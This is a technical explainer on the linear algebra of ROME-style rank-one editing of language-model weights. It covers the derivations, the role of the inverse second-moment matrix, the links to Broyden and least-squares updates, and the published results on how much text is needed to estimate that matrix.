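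A more obvious edit would set t = 0 and leave the second column of W₀ unchanged. The output for (0, 1) would then stay the same, but the output for (1, 1) would move by 2, and the total squared error would be 8. With ROME's edit, the error is 1 on each of these two keys. The two edits differ by a matrix E with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), which moves the outputs for the three keys by 0, 1 and 1. So ‖EK₀‖² = 2, which is the extra squared error derived in the uniqueness argument.

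In this example the target key is also one of the preserved keys. The objective penalizes moving its output away from (1, 0), but the condition requires (3, 0). Because the condition must hold exactly, minimizing the objective can only limit the error on the other preserved keys.

### The minimum disturbance

The cost of the best edit follows in one line from ΔC = Λk∗ᵀ and Δk∗ = r:

‖ΔK₀‖² = tr(ΔCΔᵀ) = tr(Λ(Δk∗)ᵀ) = Λᵀr = ‖r‖² / s

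In the example, ‖r‖² is 4 and s is 2/3, so the cost is again 4/(2/3) = 6. If C is an average over the preserved keys, the same formula gives the average disturbance per key. Averaging over the three keys divides C by 3, which multiplies s by 3 to give 2, and the cost becomes 4/2 = 2.

The formula separates the two things that make an edit expensive. The numerator depends on how far the output has to move. An edit that needs twice the change in output causes four times the squared disturbance. The denominator depends only on the target key and the preserved keys, and no choice of new value can alter it. (What makes s large or small depends on how C treats different directions, which the next section covers.)

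When the target key is one of the preserved keys, its output has to change by r, so the total disturbance is at least ‖r‖². The formula then implies that s is at most 1, provided that C is the sum and not the average. In the example, the target key accounts for 4 of the total disturbance of 6.

Half the minimum disturbance is ‖r‖²/(2s), and its gradient with respect to the new value v∗ is r/s, which is Λ. Each multiplier is therefore the rate at which half the minimum disturbance grows as the corresponding entry of v∗ increases. With Λ = (3, 0), raising the first entry of v∗ from 3 to 3.01 adds about 0.03 to half the minimum disturbance.

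Makelov and colleagues reached the same update from a problem about random inputs. They model the key as a random vector x, normally distributed with mean zero and covariance Σ, and assume from the start that the change has the form abᵀ. The condition then allows them to set a = r and to require bᵀk∗ = 1. The total variance of the change in output is

‖a‖² bᵀΣb

Minimizing it gives b = Σ⁻¹k∗ / (k∗ᵀΣ⁻¹k∗), which is ROME's row vector with Σ in place of C. The Lagrangian derivation shows that the best change of any rank has this form, so assuming rank one does not exclude a better solution. The keys also don't need to be normally distributed, because the calculation uses only their second moments. The zero-mean assumption does affect the interpretation, because Makelov and colleagues use the second-moment matrix as Σ, without subtracting the mean. If real keys have a nonzero mean, ROME minimizes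 the mean squared change in output, which is the variance of the change plus the squared length of its average. If an edit shifted every output by the same amount, the change would have zero variance, but ROME's objective would still penalize it.

### The same answer by a change of variables

A second derivation replaces the Lagrangian with a change of coordinates. Let C^(1/2) be the symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues whose square is C, and let C^(−1/2) be its inverse. Define

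Δ′ = ΔC^(1/2)

k′ = C^(−1/2)k∗

The objective is then the squared norm of a single matrix, because ‖ΔK₀‖² = tr(ΔCΔᵀ) = ‖Δ′‖². The constraint Δk∗ = r becomes Δ′k′ = r, because Δ′k′ = ΔC^(1/2)C^(−1/2)k∗ = Δk∗. The problem is now to find the matrix Δ′ with the smallest norm that maps k′ to r.

Statisticians call this change of coordinates whitening. Applying it to every preserved key makes the second-moment matrix of the transformed keys the identity, so their mean squared component is the same in every direction.

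The smallest matrix can again be found row by row. Row i must have a dot product of rᵢ with k′. Any part of the row at right angles to k′ adds length without affecting the dot product, so the shortest possible row is a multiple of k′. Putting the rows together gives

Δ′ = r k′ᵀ / (k′ᵀk′)

The denominator is k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗, so the leverage s is the squared length of the whitened key. The squared size of Δ′ is ‖r‖²/s, the same minimum as before. Multiplying Δ′ on the right by C^(−1/2) converts it back to the original coordinates and gives ROME's formula.

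In the three-key example, C^(−1/2) has rows of about (0.789, −0.211) and (−0.211, 0.789). The whitened target key is the first column of this matrix, and its squared length is 2/3. The smallest matrix that sends this vector to (2, 0) has rows of about (2.366, −0.634) and (0, 0), and the squares of its entries add up to 6. Undoing the whitening gives rows (2, −1) and (0, 0), as before.

The whitened problem is much older than language models. In the 1960s, Charles Broyden was solving systems of nonlinear equations for reactor models at the English Electric Company. Newton's method for such systems needs the Jacobian, the matrix of all the partial derivatives, and recomputing it at every step was expensive. Broyden instead corrected the previous estimate so that it agreed with the most recent step, and required that its action on all directions orthogonal to that step stay the same. Griewank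 (2012), in *Broyden Updating, the Good and the Bad!*, gives the resulting formula. With B for the estimate, p for the step and y for the change in function values that the new estimate should return for p, the correction is

(y − Bp)pᵀ / (pᵀp)

This has the same form as Δ′, with the step in place of the whitened key. Broyden called it pure serendipity that the correction has rank one. Jorge Moré later gave a short proof that it is the smallest correction in the Frobenius norm. The proof uses Pythagoras' theorem, as does the identity used to show that ROME's minimum is unique. In both cases, the edited matrix is the nearest to the old one among all matrices that satisfy the new equation.

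Broyden's matrices were square, but W₀ has four times as many columns as rows. Bourji and Walker (1990), in *Least-Change Secant Updates of Nonsquare Matrices*, extended the result to matrices of any shape and obtained the same formula. Rescaling the problem first also has a precedent. *Convergence of Least-Change Secant Update Methods* (1981) describes scaling the variables, making the smallest correction and then undoing the scaling, and notes that this is equivalent to minimizing a weighted Frobenius norm. The ideal scaling there depends on a matrix that is unknown in practice, so the user has to choose a substitute. In ROME, the preserved keys determine the scaling through C.

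If C is a multiple of the identity, whitening only rescales the keys, and ROME's update is exactly Broyden's. The "more obvious edit" in the three-key example, with a total of 8, is Broyden's update without whitening. Its matrix is smaller than ROME's (the squared entries sum to 4, against 5 for ROME's), but it changes the preserved outputs more.

Griewank also notes that a second correction leaves the first one intact only if the two steps are orthogonal. For two ROME edits that use the same C, the corresponding condition is k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ = 0, where k₁ and k₂ are the two target keys. Otherwise, the second edit changes the output that the first one set for k₁, unless the second edit's residual is zero. The guarantee that Ŵk∗ = v∗ therefore covers only the latest edit, unless the problem includes the earlier ones as further conditions.

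### What Bau and colleagues had already derived

Before ROME, Bau and colleagues had derived the update Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ for image generators by the same subtraction of the normal equations. They pointed out that the direction C⁻¹k∗ depends only on the target key and the overall statistics of the keys, so C can be computed once and reused. The new value affects only Λ. In ROME, for example, moving the Space Needle to Paris and moving it to Rome both add multiples of the same row vector to the rows of W₀, and only the multiples differ.

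For a purely linear layer, their appendix also shows how to find Λ. The condition and the form of the update together make a system of linear equations in Ŵ and Λ:

Ŵ − Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ = W₀

Ŵk∗ = v∗

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Λ = r/s, so this system already implied the closed form. But Bau and colleagues did not solve it in their experiments, because the layers they edited were not linear. After the matrix multiplication, a block of their generator applies further operations, which can include a bias, normalization, style modulation (rescaling features to control the look of the image) and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They specified the desired output after these operations.

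A ReLU alone is enough to break the formula for Λ. Suppose that the desired output for some feature is 0. Any negative input to the ReLU produces it, so infinitely many values of Λ work. If the desired output is negative, none does. The direction C⁻¹k∗ remains usable, because it concerns the inputs to the matrix, and later operations do not affect those. Bau and colleagues therefore fixed the direction and searched for Λ numerically, by minimizing

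‖v∗ − f(k∗; W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ)‖

where f stands for the whole nonlinear layer. Their edits also had to set the features of a whole region of the image, which involves many keys at once. In their main method, they let gradient descent change the layer's weights freely and, every ten steps, projected the result back onto the allowed directions. Applying one change took about eight seconds on a single graphics processor.

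Bau and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence that the derived direction is useful even when the formula for Λ is not. In one experiment, a rank-one edit replaced church domes with trees. Across 10,000 images, they measured how many dome pixels changed as intended and how much the rest of the image changed. They measured the latter with LPIPS, a perceptual difference score where lower is better.

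| What the optimizer could change | Dome pixels changed as intended | Change outside the domes |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, projected onto the derived direction | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| Λ only, with the direction fixed | 59.4% | 0.13 |
| One layer, in any direction | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| All weights | 10.2% | 0.31 |

Allowing any direction within the layer caused fifteen times as much change outside the domes as the main method did, and it changed fewer of the dome pixels. The methods in the first two rows search the same family of rank-one changes, but because of the nonlinearity they ended at different edits, one more effective and the other less disruptive. In a linear layer with a single target key, no search would be needed because only one Λ satisfies the condition.

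For these edits, the user marked a few places where the new rule should apply. Bau and colleagues whitened the keys at those places with C^(−1/2) and kept the direction that best summarized them. For a single key, this procedure gives C⁻¹k∗ again. A direction taken from only one image changed 39.7 percent of dome pixels, compared with 48.7 percent for a direction taken from several examples. ROME also combines several contexts, but it averages the keys before whitening.

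### What the fully connected layer made possible

The layer that Meng and colleagues edit also has a nonlinearity, but it comes before the projection matrix, so the key already includes its effect. After the matrix, the MLP only adds a bias, which cancels in the residual. The output at the target key is therefore a linear function of Ŵ, and Λ can be found by dividing r by s. This let ROME use a closed form where the earlier method needed an optimizer. The advance came more from the choice of layer and of where to specify the value than from new algebra.

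The layers above the edited one are nonlinear, so no formula gives the output vector that will make the model predict "Paris". ROME finds this vector by gradient descent, then computes the weights in closed form. Bau and colleagues instead had the user set the target by copying features from one image to another, then optimized the weights to reach it.

For a fixed key, searching over v∗ and searching over Λ cover the same set of edits, since each v∗ corresponds to exactly one Λ through

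v∗ = W₀k∗ + sΛ

The search for v∗ changes the MLP output only at the subject's last token, but the weight update Δ changes it at every token position whose key has a nonzero dot product with C⁻¹k∗.

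## What does the inverse second-moment matrix do to an edit?

To find how far an edit moves the output at another token position, multiply Δ by the key k at that position:

Δk = r (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / s

Everything after r is a single number, the cross-talk coefficient, so an edit can only shift outputs along the direction of r. The coefficient sets the size and sign of each shift. It is 1 at the target key, and a key with a coefficient of 0.1 receives a tenth of the edit.

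In the three-key example, dividing C⁻¹k∗ = (2/3, −1/3) by s = 2/3 gives the row (1, −1/2). Its dot products with (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) are 1, 1/2 and −1/2, and multiplying these by r = (2, 0) gives the changes found earlier. The row's dot product with (1, 2) is 0, so the edit does not change that key's output, even though it is not one of the preserved keys.

After whitening, the coefficient is the cosine of the angle between the two keys, multiplied by the length of k and divided by the length of k∗. Interference between two keys is therefore unequal when their whitened lengths differ. If the cosine is 0.1 and the second whitened key is twice as long as the first, editing the first key moves the second one's output by 0.2 of the residual, while editing the second moves the first one's output by only 0.05.

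Hu, Cao and colleagues derived the same coefficient in *Knowledge in Superposition* and calculated it for every pair among 128 facts from CounterFact, in eleven models ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. In every layer of every model, the coefficients peaked sharply near zero but had heavy tails, which means that most pairs of facts barely interfere but a few interfere a great deal. Larger models had coefficients closer to zero.

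The coefficient also determines whether an edit reaches a reworded question, where the key is slightly different and a value near 1 is desirable. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* calls the coefficient "trigger strength" and reports its largest value across token positions for ROME edits of LLaDA-8B. This value averaged about 0.61 on paraphrases and 0.03 on neighborhood prompts about other subjects. On reverse questions, which name the object and ask for the subject, it was 0.08, and the edit had almost no effect on the answers.

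### Common and rare directions

The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular directions in key space. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue λ is the sum of the preserved keys' squared components along it, so λ is large where keys from ordinary text have large components overall. Multiplying k∗ by C⁻¹ divides its component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue.

The division by the eigenvalue λ comes from a trade-off. The row that multiplies incoming keys must have a dot product of 1 with k∗, and any direction in which k∗ has a component can contribute to that total. If the component of k∗ along some eigenvector is c, putting weight b on that direction adds bc to the dot product and λb² to the disturbance (per unit of squared residual). The total disturbance is smallest when each b is proportional to c/λ. The row's response to k∗ then comes mostly from what is distinctive about that key.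 Some of the activity in the key for "Space Needle" presumably occurs at many other tokens, and a row that responded to it would respond at those tokens too.

In the three-key example, the direction (1, 1) has eigenvalue 3 and the direction (1, −1) has eigenvalue 1. The target key (1, 0) is made up of equal parts of both:

(1, 0) = (1/2, 1/2) + (1/2, −1/2)

Dividing the first part by 3 and the second by 1 gives (1/6, 1/6) + (1/2, −1/2) = (2/3, −1/3). The inverse turns the row away from (1, 1), the direction in which the preserved keys have the largest second moment.

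### What leverage measures

In the same terms, the leverage s is the sum of c²/λ over the eigenvectors. It is large when k∗ has sizable components in directions where ordinary keys usually have small ones. Statisticians use the same expression in regression, where a data point with high leverage can pull the fitted line toward itself because the other points do little to constrain the line there.

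Bau and colleagues also interpret the leverage s as a measure of how surprising k∗ is. If ordinary keys follow a normal distribution with mean zero, then s/2 plus a constant is the length of the message needed to describe k∗ in a code designed for ordinary keys.

Leverage also determines the average cross-talk. Since the minimum disturbance is ‖r‖²/s, the squared coefficients of the preserved keys add up to 1/s, or average 1/s if C is an average over keys. In that case, the average leverage of the preserved keys is the trace of C⁻¹C, which is the number of dimensions, 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. An edit at a key with that leverage has a mean squared coefficient of 1/6,400, so a typical output moves by about 1/80 of the residual, or 1.25 percent. A target key with four times the leverage would halve that movement.

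Because 1/s is never zero, some cross-talk is unavoidable whenever the preserved keys span the space. Hu and colleagues require the coefficients to be exactly zero for lossless editing, which no edit of this kind can achieve for all the preserved keys. The average also hides the heavy tails, since a few keys can receive a third of the edit even when the mean is 1.25 percent.

The length of k∗ matters as well as its direction, since doubling k∗ quadruples s. In the example, (1, 1) is longer than (1, 0) but has the same leverage of 2/3, because its extra length lies in the most common direction.

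### Replacing C with the identity

Setting C to the identity matrix removes the correction and leaves Broyden's update, the smallest change to the weights that meets the constraint:

Δ = r k∗ᵀ / (k∗ᵀk∗)

If the identity replaces C⁻¹, the cross-talk coefficient becomes k∗ᵀk / (k∗ᵀk∗), which depends only on the overlap between the original keys. In the three-key example, the coefficients are then 1, 1 and 0, and the disturbance is 8, compared with 6 for ROME, even though the output for (0, 1) does not change. So C⁻¹ does not protect each preserved key individually, and it can disturb some keys more than the identity would.

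How much the identity costs in general depends on how uneven the eigenvalues are. The ratio of its disturbance to ROME's is

(k∗ᵀCk∗)(k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗) / (k∗ᵀk∗)²

The ratio is 1 when k∗ points along an eigenvector, because C⁻¹ then only rescales it. By Kantorovich's inequality, the ratio cannot exceed (λ₁ + λ₂)² / (4λ₁λ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. For eigenvalues of 3 and 1 this limit is 4/3, which equals the example's ratio of 8/6. If λ₁ were 10,000 times λ₂, the limit would be about 2,500. A key reaches the limit only if it is split equally between the eigenvectors for λ₁ and λ₂, so most keys would fall well short of it.

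The ROME code lets users choose between C and the identity through a setting called mom2_adjustment. When it is off, the code skips the multiplication by C⁻¹ and uses the averaged key itself. The result still satisfies the equality constraint and is still called ROME, but it is Broyden's update. Anyone comparing published ROME scores needs to know whether this setting was on.

### The scale of C and the mean of the keys

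Because rescaling C leaves ROME's update unchanged, only the relative sizes of the eigenvalues matter. This convenience depends on the equality constraint. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that writes many facts at once, penalizes the error at the target keys instead of forbidding it. For a single key, its update in one layer has 1 + s in the denominator:

Δ = r k∗ᵀC⁻¹ / (1 + s)

The output at the target key then moves by s/(1 + s) of the residual, which is 40 percent in the three-key example. Multiplying C by 10 reduces this fraction to about 6 percent, and replacing C with the identity raises it to 50 percent. With soft memorization, replacing C with the identity therefore changes the strength of the edit as well as its direction, which complicates any experiment that makes this replacement.

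C is a second-moment matrix rather than a covariance matrix because ROME's objective also penalizes a shift common to all the outputs. Subtracting the mean key would remove that penalty.

In the three-key example, the mean key is (2/3, 2/3). Using the covariance in place of C gives the row (1, 1/2), and the first entries of the three outputs change by 2, 3 and 1. These changes have a smaller variance than ROME's 2, 1 and −1, but they average 2, the size of the full residual. The total disturbance is 14, which is more than the 6 for ROME and even the 8 for the identity.

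ROME does not change the layer's bias b. If it did, subtracting the mean would make sense, because the bias could absorb the common shift. In the example, editing the matrix and the bias together would reduce the disturbance to 4, all of it at the target key.

### The same formula in older learning rules

The derivative of the squared error at one example, ½‖Wk∗ − v∗‖², is −r k∗ᵀ at W = W₀. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple η of it, so a single step adds η r k∗ᵀ. The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, applies this step to one example after another. With η = 1/(k∗ᵀk∗), a single step removes the whole error and gives the identity edit. The other rules in the table use C.

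| Rule | Change to the matrix | Change in the output at k∗ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient step, delta rule | η r k∗ᵀ | η(k∗ᵀk∗) r |
| Recursive least squares | r k∗ᵀC⁻¹ / (1 + s) | s/(1 + s) r |
| Natural gradient | η r k∗ᵀC⁻¹ | ηs r |
| ROME | r k∗ᵀC⁻¹ / s | r |

Recursive least squares updates a regression as new data arrive. If W₀ is the best fit to the old pairs, the formula in the table gives the best fit after one more pair, without refitting from scratch. The new pair counts as much as any single old one, so the output at k∗ moves only part of the way to the new value. If the new pair counted w times as much, the denominator would be 1/w + s. As w grows, this approaches s, the denominator in ROME, so ROME's update is equivalent to giving the edited fact unlimited weight.

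After each step, recursive least squares also adds k∗k∗ᵀ to C, so that later updates take the new pair into account. ROME uses the old C for its next edit.

The natural gradient multiplies an ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the model's predictions. For a linear layer whose outputs carry independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, this correction amounts to multiplying r k∗ᵀ on the right by C⁻¹, so ROME is a single natural-gradient step with η = 1/s. Methods for training whole networks use related corrections, and *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* (Frans, 2025) observes that the best-performing optimizers all apply a similar matrix-whitening transformation to the gradient.

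Some of these methods also rescale the output side of the gradient. For a single edit with an equality constraint, that would not change the update Δ. Suppose the objective uses an invertible matrix M to weight errors in some output directions more than others. Setting the gradient of the Lagrangian to zero gives MΔC = Λk∗ᵀ. Every row of Δ is still a multiple of k∗ᵀC⁻¹, and the constraint still fixes the multiples, so Δ does not depend on M.

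### Does the direction matter in practice?

Bau and colleagues replaced the domes in generated pictures of churches with pointed spires. When they restricted the weight change to directions derived with C⁻¹, 92.03 percent of dome pixels changed correctly, and the unwanted change elsewhere scored 0.02. Letting the optimizer change the same layer in any direction gave 80.69 percent and 0.29.

The constraint can make an edit less effective while reducing unwanted change. In one example, a face generator was edited to add open-mouthed smiles. Before editing, 78.37 percent of the faces were smiling. The unconstrained edit raised this to 90.94 percent, and the constrained edit raised it to 84.37 percent. But unwanted change was 0.30 without the constraint and 0.04 with it, and people who compared the two versions judged the unconstrained one more realistic only 6.8 percent of the time.

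These comparisons test the constraint as a whole. Restricting an optimizer to a few directions (ten, in the spire edit), whichever they are, prevents much of the overfitting that hundreds of free directions allow. The experiment would have needed a version restricted to the raw keys to isolate the effect of C.

The watermark experiment in "Rewriting a Deep Generative Model" comes a little closer to testing what the second-moment matrix C does. If C is replaced by its diagonal, which ignores correlations between features, the paper's method for choosing directions reduces to selecting individual features. Out of 1,000 images, the church generator put a visible watermark in the middle of 64 and at the bottom of 26. Setting the 30 most relevant features to zero removed all the middle watermarks but left 6 at the bottom. A rank-one edit using the full matrix removed them all. The comparison is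 only suggestive, because setting features to zero is cruder than optimizing new weights.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* directly tests the matrix's effect by editing LLaDA-8B with ROME on CounterFact and changing only the matrix used for whitening. LLaDA generates text by filling in masked positions, so the researchers estimated C once from ordinary text and once from text with random masks. In the table, efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood have their usual meanings, and the last column is the share of unrelated prompts on which the model's top prediction stayed the same.

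| Matrix | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Unrelated prompts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 97.20 | 59.55 | 70.94 | 83.41 |
| C from ordinary text | 97.20 | 65.32 | 72.85 | 87.96 |
| C from masked text | 98.14 | 67.92 | 73.73 | 89.92 |

The choice of matrix hardly affects efficacy, as the derivation predicts, because every version sends k∗ to v∗. It does affect the damage to unrelated prompts, where the top prediction changed in 16.6 percent of cases with the identity, 12.0 percent with C from ordinary text, and 10.1 percent with C from masked text. The gain on paraphrases is even larger, and the objective doesn't explain it, since it minimizes disturbance and has no term for paraphrases. These results come from one diffusion model, and GPT-2 XL might respond differently.

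Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, argue that C is redundant and even harmful. They studied edits that change several facts about one subject, using a MEMIT-style update on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These edits often failed when the user phrased the fact as a question or an instruction. The keys for the different phrasings were similar, with cosines of 0.88 to 0.92 in Qwen, but C⁻¹ magnifies any difference that lies in a rare direction. On average, the edit's contribution to the output differed by 26.1 units between the original phrasing and the new ones, which is more than the random error of about 23.3 that the model could tolerate. Replacing C with the identity reduced the difference to 17.4.

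Their complete method combines the identity with a new way of computing the value. In Qwen it raised efficacy on instructions from 75.5 to 86.7 percent, compared with the best earlier method. The score on unrelated facts hardly moved:

| Score on unrelated facts | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Best earlier method, with C | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| New method, with the identity | 63.3 | 64.8 |

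Liu and colleagues explain this by saying that keys for different subjects are nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.04 in Qwen. If the keys barely overlap, C⁻¹ has little cross-talk to remove.

The concern about rewordings is reasonable, but the mathematical argument for it does not hold up. If δ is the difference between two phrasings' keys, the difference in an edit's contribution is proportional to k∗ᵀC⁻¹δ. The argument instead bounds the length of C⁻¹δ, which can be large even when that dot product is small. It also relies on the dot product being close to zero, but then the edit would respond almost equally to both phrasings and there would be no trap. The measured drop from 26.1 to 17.4 is better evidence, but under soft memorization, replacing C⁻¹ with the identity also changes the strength of the edit, so the drop is not due to direction alone. In Llama, the difference fell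 only from 2.6 to 2.2 and stayed above the tolerance of 1.7.

The small losses on unrelated facts are limited evidence that side effects are small, because unrelated facts are an insensitive test, as the zsRE results for GPT-2 XL showed. Even on this test, the loss from editing was twice as large with the identity as with C in Qwen (1.0 point against 0.5) and five times as large in Llama (0.5 against 0.1). C doesn't reliably protect closely related subjects, though. The keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a cosine of about 0.5, and after an edit saying that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, the model credited the iPhone 11 to Musk or his company with either matrix.

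For ROME itself, the LLaDA experiment deserves more weight because it varied only the matrix. C also improved results on paraphrases in that experiment, whereas a covariance trap would be expected to worsen them. The trap may still occur when several facts share one value, where the model tolerates only much smaller errors.

Dividing by small eigenvalues carries another risk. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue that an edit to an image classifier damages existing associations when the target key lies partly outside the span of the keys used to compute C, as can happen when the edit concerns an unfamiliar kind of image. This is not true for the keys in the sample, because the best edit acts only along a direction in which they have no component. The danger is to keys missing from the sample, which may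 have a component in that direction. A small eigenvalue can mean that keys from text rarely point in a direction, or only that C was computed from too little text, and the formula does not distinguish between the two cases.

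## How is the second-moment matrix estimated, and how much text does it take?

Nobody can look up the keys that a projection matrix stored during training. Many developers keep their training data private, and even with the data, each key also depends on the weights below the matrix, which kept changing as the model trained. But the update needs only the second moments of the keys. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, assumes that the stored keys resemble a random sample of the layer's inputs and estimates the second-moment matrix C by running ordinary text through the finished model. ROME estimates C the same way.

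The assumption matters less than it may seem, because the objective preserves the layer's current outputs and the choice of text only determines which of them the edit protects. The sample must be large enough and resemble the text that the edited model will process later, but it does not have to match a hidden list of memories.

### Collecting the keys

ROME uses random Wikipedia articles from a snapshot dated May 1, 2020. It runs each article through the model, up to the maximum input length (1,024 tokens for GPT-2 XL), and records the key at every token in the layer to be edited, using 32-bit precision.

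C is estimated from every token, not only the last tokens of subjects, so common tokens dominate it. A comma contributes an outer product each time it occurs, while "Space Needle" may contribute none. This weighting is consistent with an objective that averages the disturbance over ordinary text. But neighborhood prompts test the keys of other subjects, which are only a small part of that average. A sample restricted to subjects would protect those keys more and ordinary words less.

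The software can discard each key after adding its outer product with itself to a running total. For GPT-2 XL, the total is a 6,400 × 6,400 matrix that takes up about 164 megabytes, whereas storing 44 million separate keys would take about 1.1 terabytes. For GPT-J, whose keys have 16,384 entries, the matrix takes up about 1.1 gigabytes. The software computes the matrix once per layer and reuses it for all later edits to that layer.

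### 100,000 vectors or 100,000 texts?

Published accounts differ on the sample size. The ROME paper describes sampling 100,000 key vectors. For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues report using "100,000 samples" of Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but don't define a sample. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number for MEMIT at about 44 million vectors per edited layer.

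The figures agree if each sample is a whole text. Dividing 44 million tokens by 100,000 samples gives 440 tokens per sample, a plausible average for Wikipedia articles when the longest are cut off at the model's input limit.

Running times support the same conclusion. Gupta and colleagues report that the full computation for one layer of GPT-2 XL takes about 1.5 hours on an A6000 graphics processor. At that speed, 100,000 tokens would take 12 seconds. Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) estimate in *LOKI* that 100,000 Wikipedia samples take 80 minutes for the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a newer H200 processor. If each sample were one vector, the H200 would handle about 21 tokens per second, far too slow for a processor that reads whole passages in parallel.

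The 100,000 is therefore most likely a count of texts, so ROME's description probably uses the wrong unit. Anyone who follows it literally will collect about 440 times fewer keys than the 44 million.

### The minimum number of keys

Each sampled key adds a matrix of rank one to C, so an inverse requires at least as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries:

| Model | Minimum number of keys | 44 million as a multiple of the minimum |
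|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | about 6,900 |
| Llama-2-7B | about 11,000 | about 4,000 |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | about 2,700 |

For MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues put the minimum at 6,399 keys rather than 6,400, because MEMIT adds the target key's outer product to C before inverting it. ROME inverts C alone, so it needs all 6,400.

A sample of 6,400 tokens can still fall short of the minimum because the keys must be independent. Tokens from one article share a topic and much of their context, and common words recur. With Llama-2, Gupta and colleagues sometimes found that a sample of the minimum size gave a matrix with no inverse.

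### Editing with less text

Gupta and colleagues tested how far they could reduce the sample before edits got worse. They call the versions with smaller samples FastROME, FastMEMIT and FastEMMET (EMMET is the batch form of ROME). These differ from the original algorithms only in the number of keys used to compute C. They edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B on CounterFact, in batches of 1 to 1,024 facts.

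The first table gives the overall score S for EMMET with one fact per batch, averaged over 1,000 edits. The second gives the neighborhood score from the same edits.

| Overall score | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of keys | 49.93 | 50.47 | 50.26 |
| 2 times the minimum | 82.57 | 87.73 | 74.42 |
| 10 times the minimum | 83.89 | 89.51 | 79.30 |
| About 44 million keys | 83.57 | 89.73 | 80.75 |

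| Neighborhood score | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of keys | 49.09 | 50.01 | 50.15 |
| 2 times the minimum | 63.61 | 71.81 | 49.54 |
| 10 times the minimum | 66.55 | 76.55 | 56.72 |
| About 44 million keys | 65.59 | 77.59 | 59.00 |

Gupta and colleagues treat EMMET with one fact per batch as equivalent to ROME, but in these experiments EMMET edited several layers, while ROME edits one. That may be why the full-data score for GPT-2 XL is 83.57, below the 89.2 that ROME reached in the earlier comparison. The tables show the effect of sample size more reliably than they show ROME's absolute performance.

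At the minimum, efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores all fall to about 50. GPT-2 XL then prefers the new object about half the time, whichever subject the prompt names, so the edit has broken the model's ability to recall the facts in the test. An edit with no effect would have left the scores near their unedited values, which were about 22 for efficacy and 78 for neighborhood in the earlier comparison.

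Doubling the minimum sample restores most of the overall score, but a larger loss remains on neighborhood prompts. In GPT-J, single edits with twice the minimum sample scored 5.8 points lower on these prompts than edits with the full sample. The overall score was only 2 points lower, partly because the paraphrase score was higher, at 97.4 compared with 94.95 for the full sample.

Llama-2 needs more text. Gupta and colleagues write that EMMET keeps at least 95 percent of its full-data performance at twice the minimum, but for single edits they report a score of 74.42 at that size and 80.75 with the full data, which is only 92 percent. At four times the minimum, the score is 77.68, which is above 95 percent of the full-data score.

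They generally recommend ten times the minimum, which is 64,000 tokens for GPT-2 XL and about 164,000 for GPT-J, each less than 0.4 percent of the usual 44 million. (Their paper also gives 12,288 tokens as three times the minimum for GPT-2 XL, but the correct figure is 19,200.) With a sample of this size, the neighborhood score for single edits falls by 1.0 point in GPT-J and 2.3 in Llama-2, and rises by 1.0 in GPT-2 XL. These results support using a much smaller sample for single edits, though less strongly for Llama-2.

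FastMEMIT sometimes scored higher than MEMIT with the full sample. For single edits in GPT-2 XL, twice the minimum gave an overall score of 83.99, against 83.56 with all the text:

| MEMIT on GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the minimum | 100.0 | 92.45 | 67.12 |
| About 44 million keys | 97.2 | 86.55 | 71.14 |

This probably reflects a stronger edit more than a better estimate of C. A small sample tends to make C⁻¹ too large, which raises the leverage s. Under soft memorization, a higher s strengthens the edit. The scores fit this explanation, since efficacy and paraphrasing improve while damage to neighbors increases. A user with the full sample could strengthen the edit directly by giving less weight to preservation.

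For Llama-2, FastMEMIT scored 64.97 at twice the minimum and 83.82 at ten times the minimum, compared with 78.98 for the full sample.

### Why a barely invertible matrix fails

In a small sample, some eigenvalues of C are tiny only because few sampled keys happened to point along the corresponding eigenvectors. Inverting C turns an eigenvalue of 0.001 into 1,000, so the formula weights these directions heavily.

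An example in two dimensions shows the effect. Suppose that the sample contains only the minimum of two keys, (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which are nearly parallel. Then

C has rows (2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.01)

C⁻¹ has rows (1, −10) and (−10, 200)

The eigenvalues of C are about 2 and 0.005. For the target key (1, 0.2), C⁻¹k∗ is (−1, 30) and the leverage is 5, so the row that multiplies incoming keys is (−0.2, 6). The two sampled keys receive −0.2 and 0.4 times the residual, so the edit looks harmless by the objective. But a key outside the sample, (1, −0.2), receives −1.4 times the residual, so its output moves further than the output at the target key, and in the opposite direction.

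This explains how efficacy can collapse even though the update satisfies Ŵk∗ = v∗. The constraint applies only to k∗, and the subject's key in a test prompt differs slightly from it. A row with very large entries magnifies that difference. It also produces large outputs for the other tokens in the prompt, and later layers then receive the damaged outputs.

A common remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to C before inverting it:

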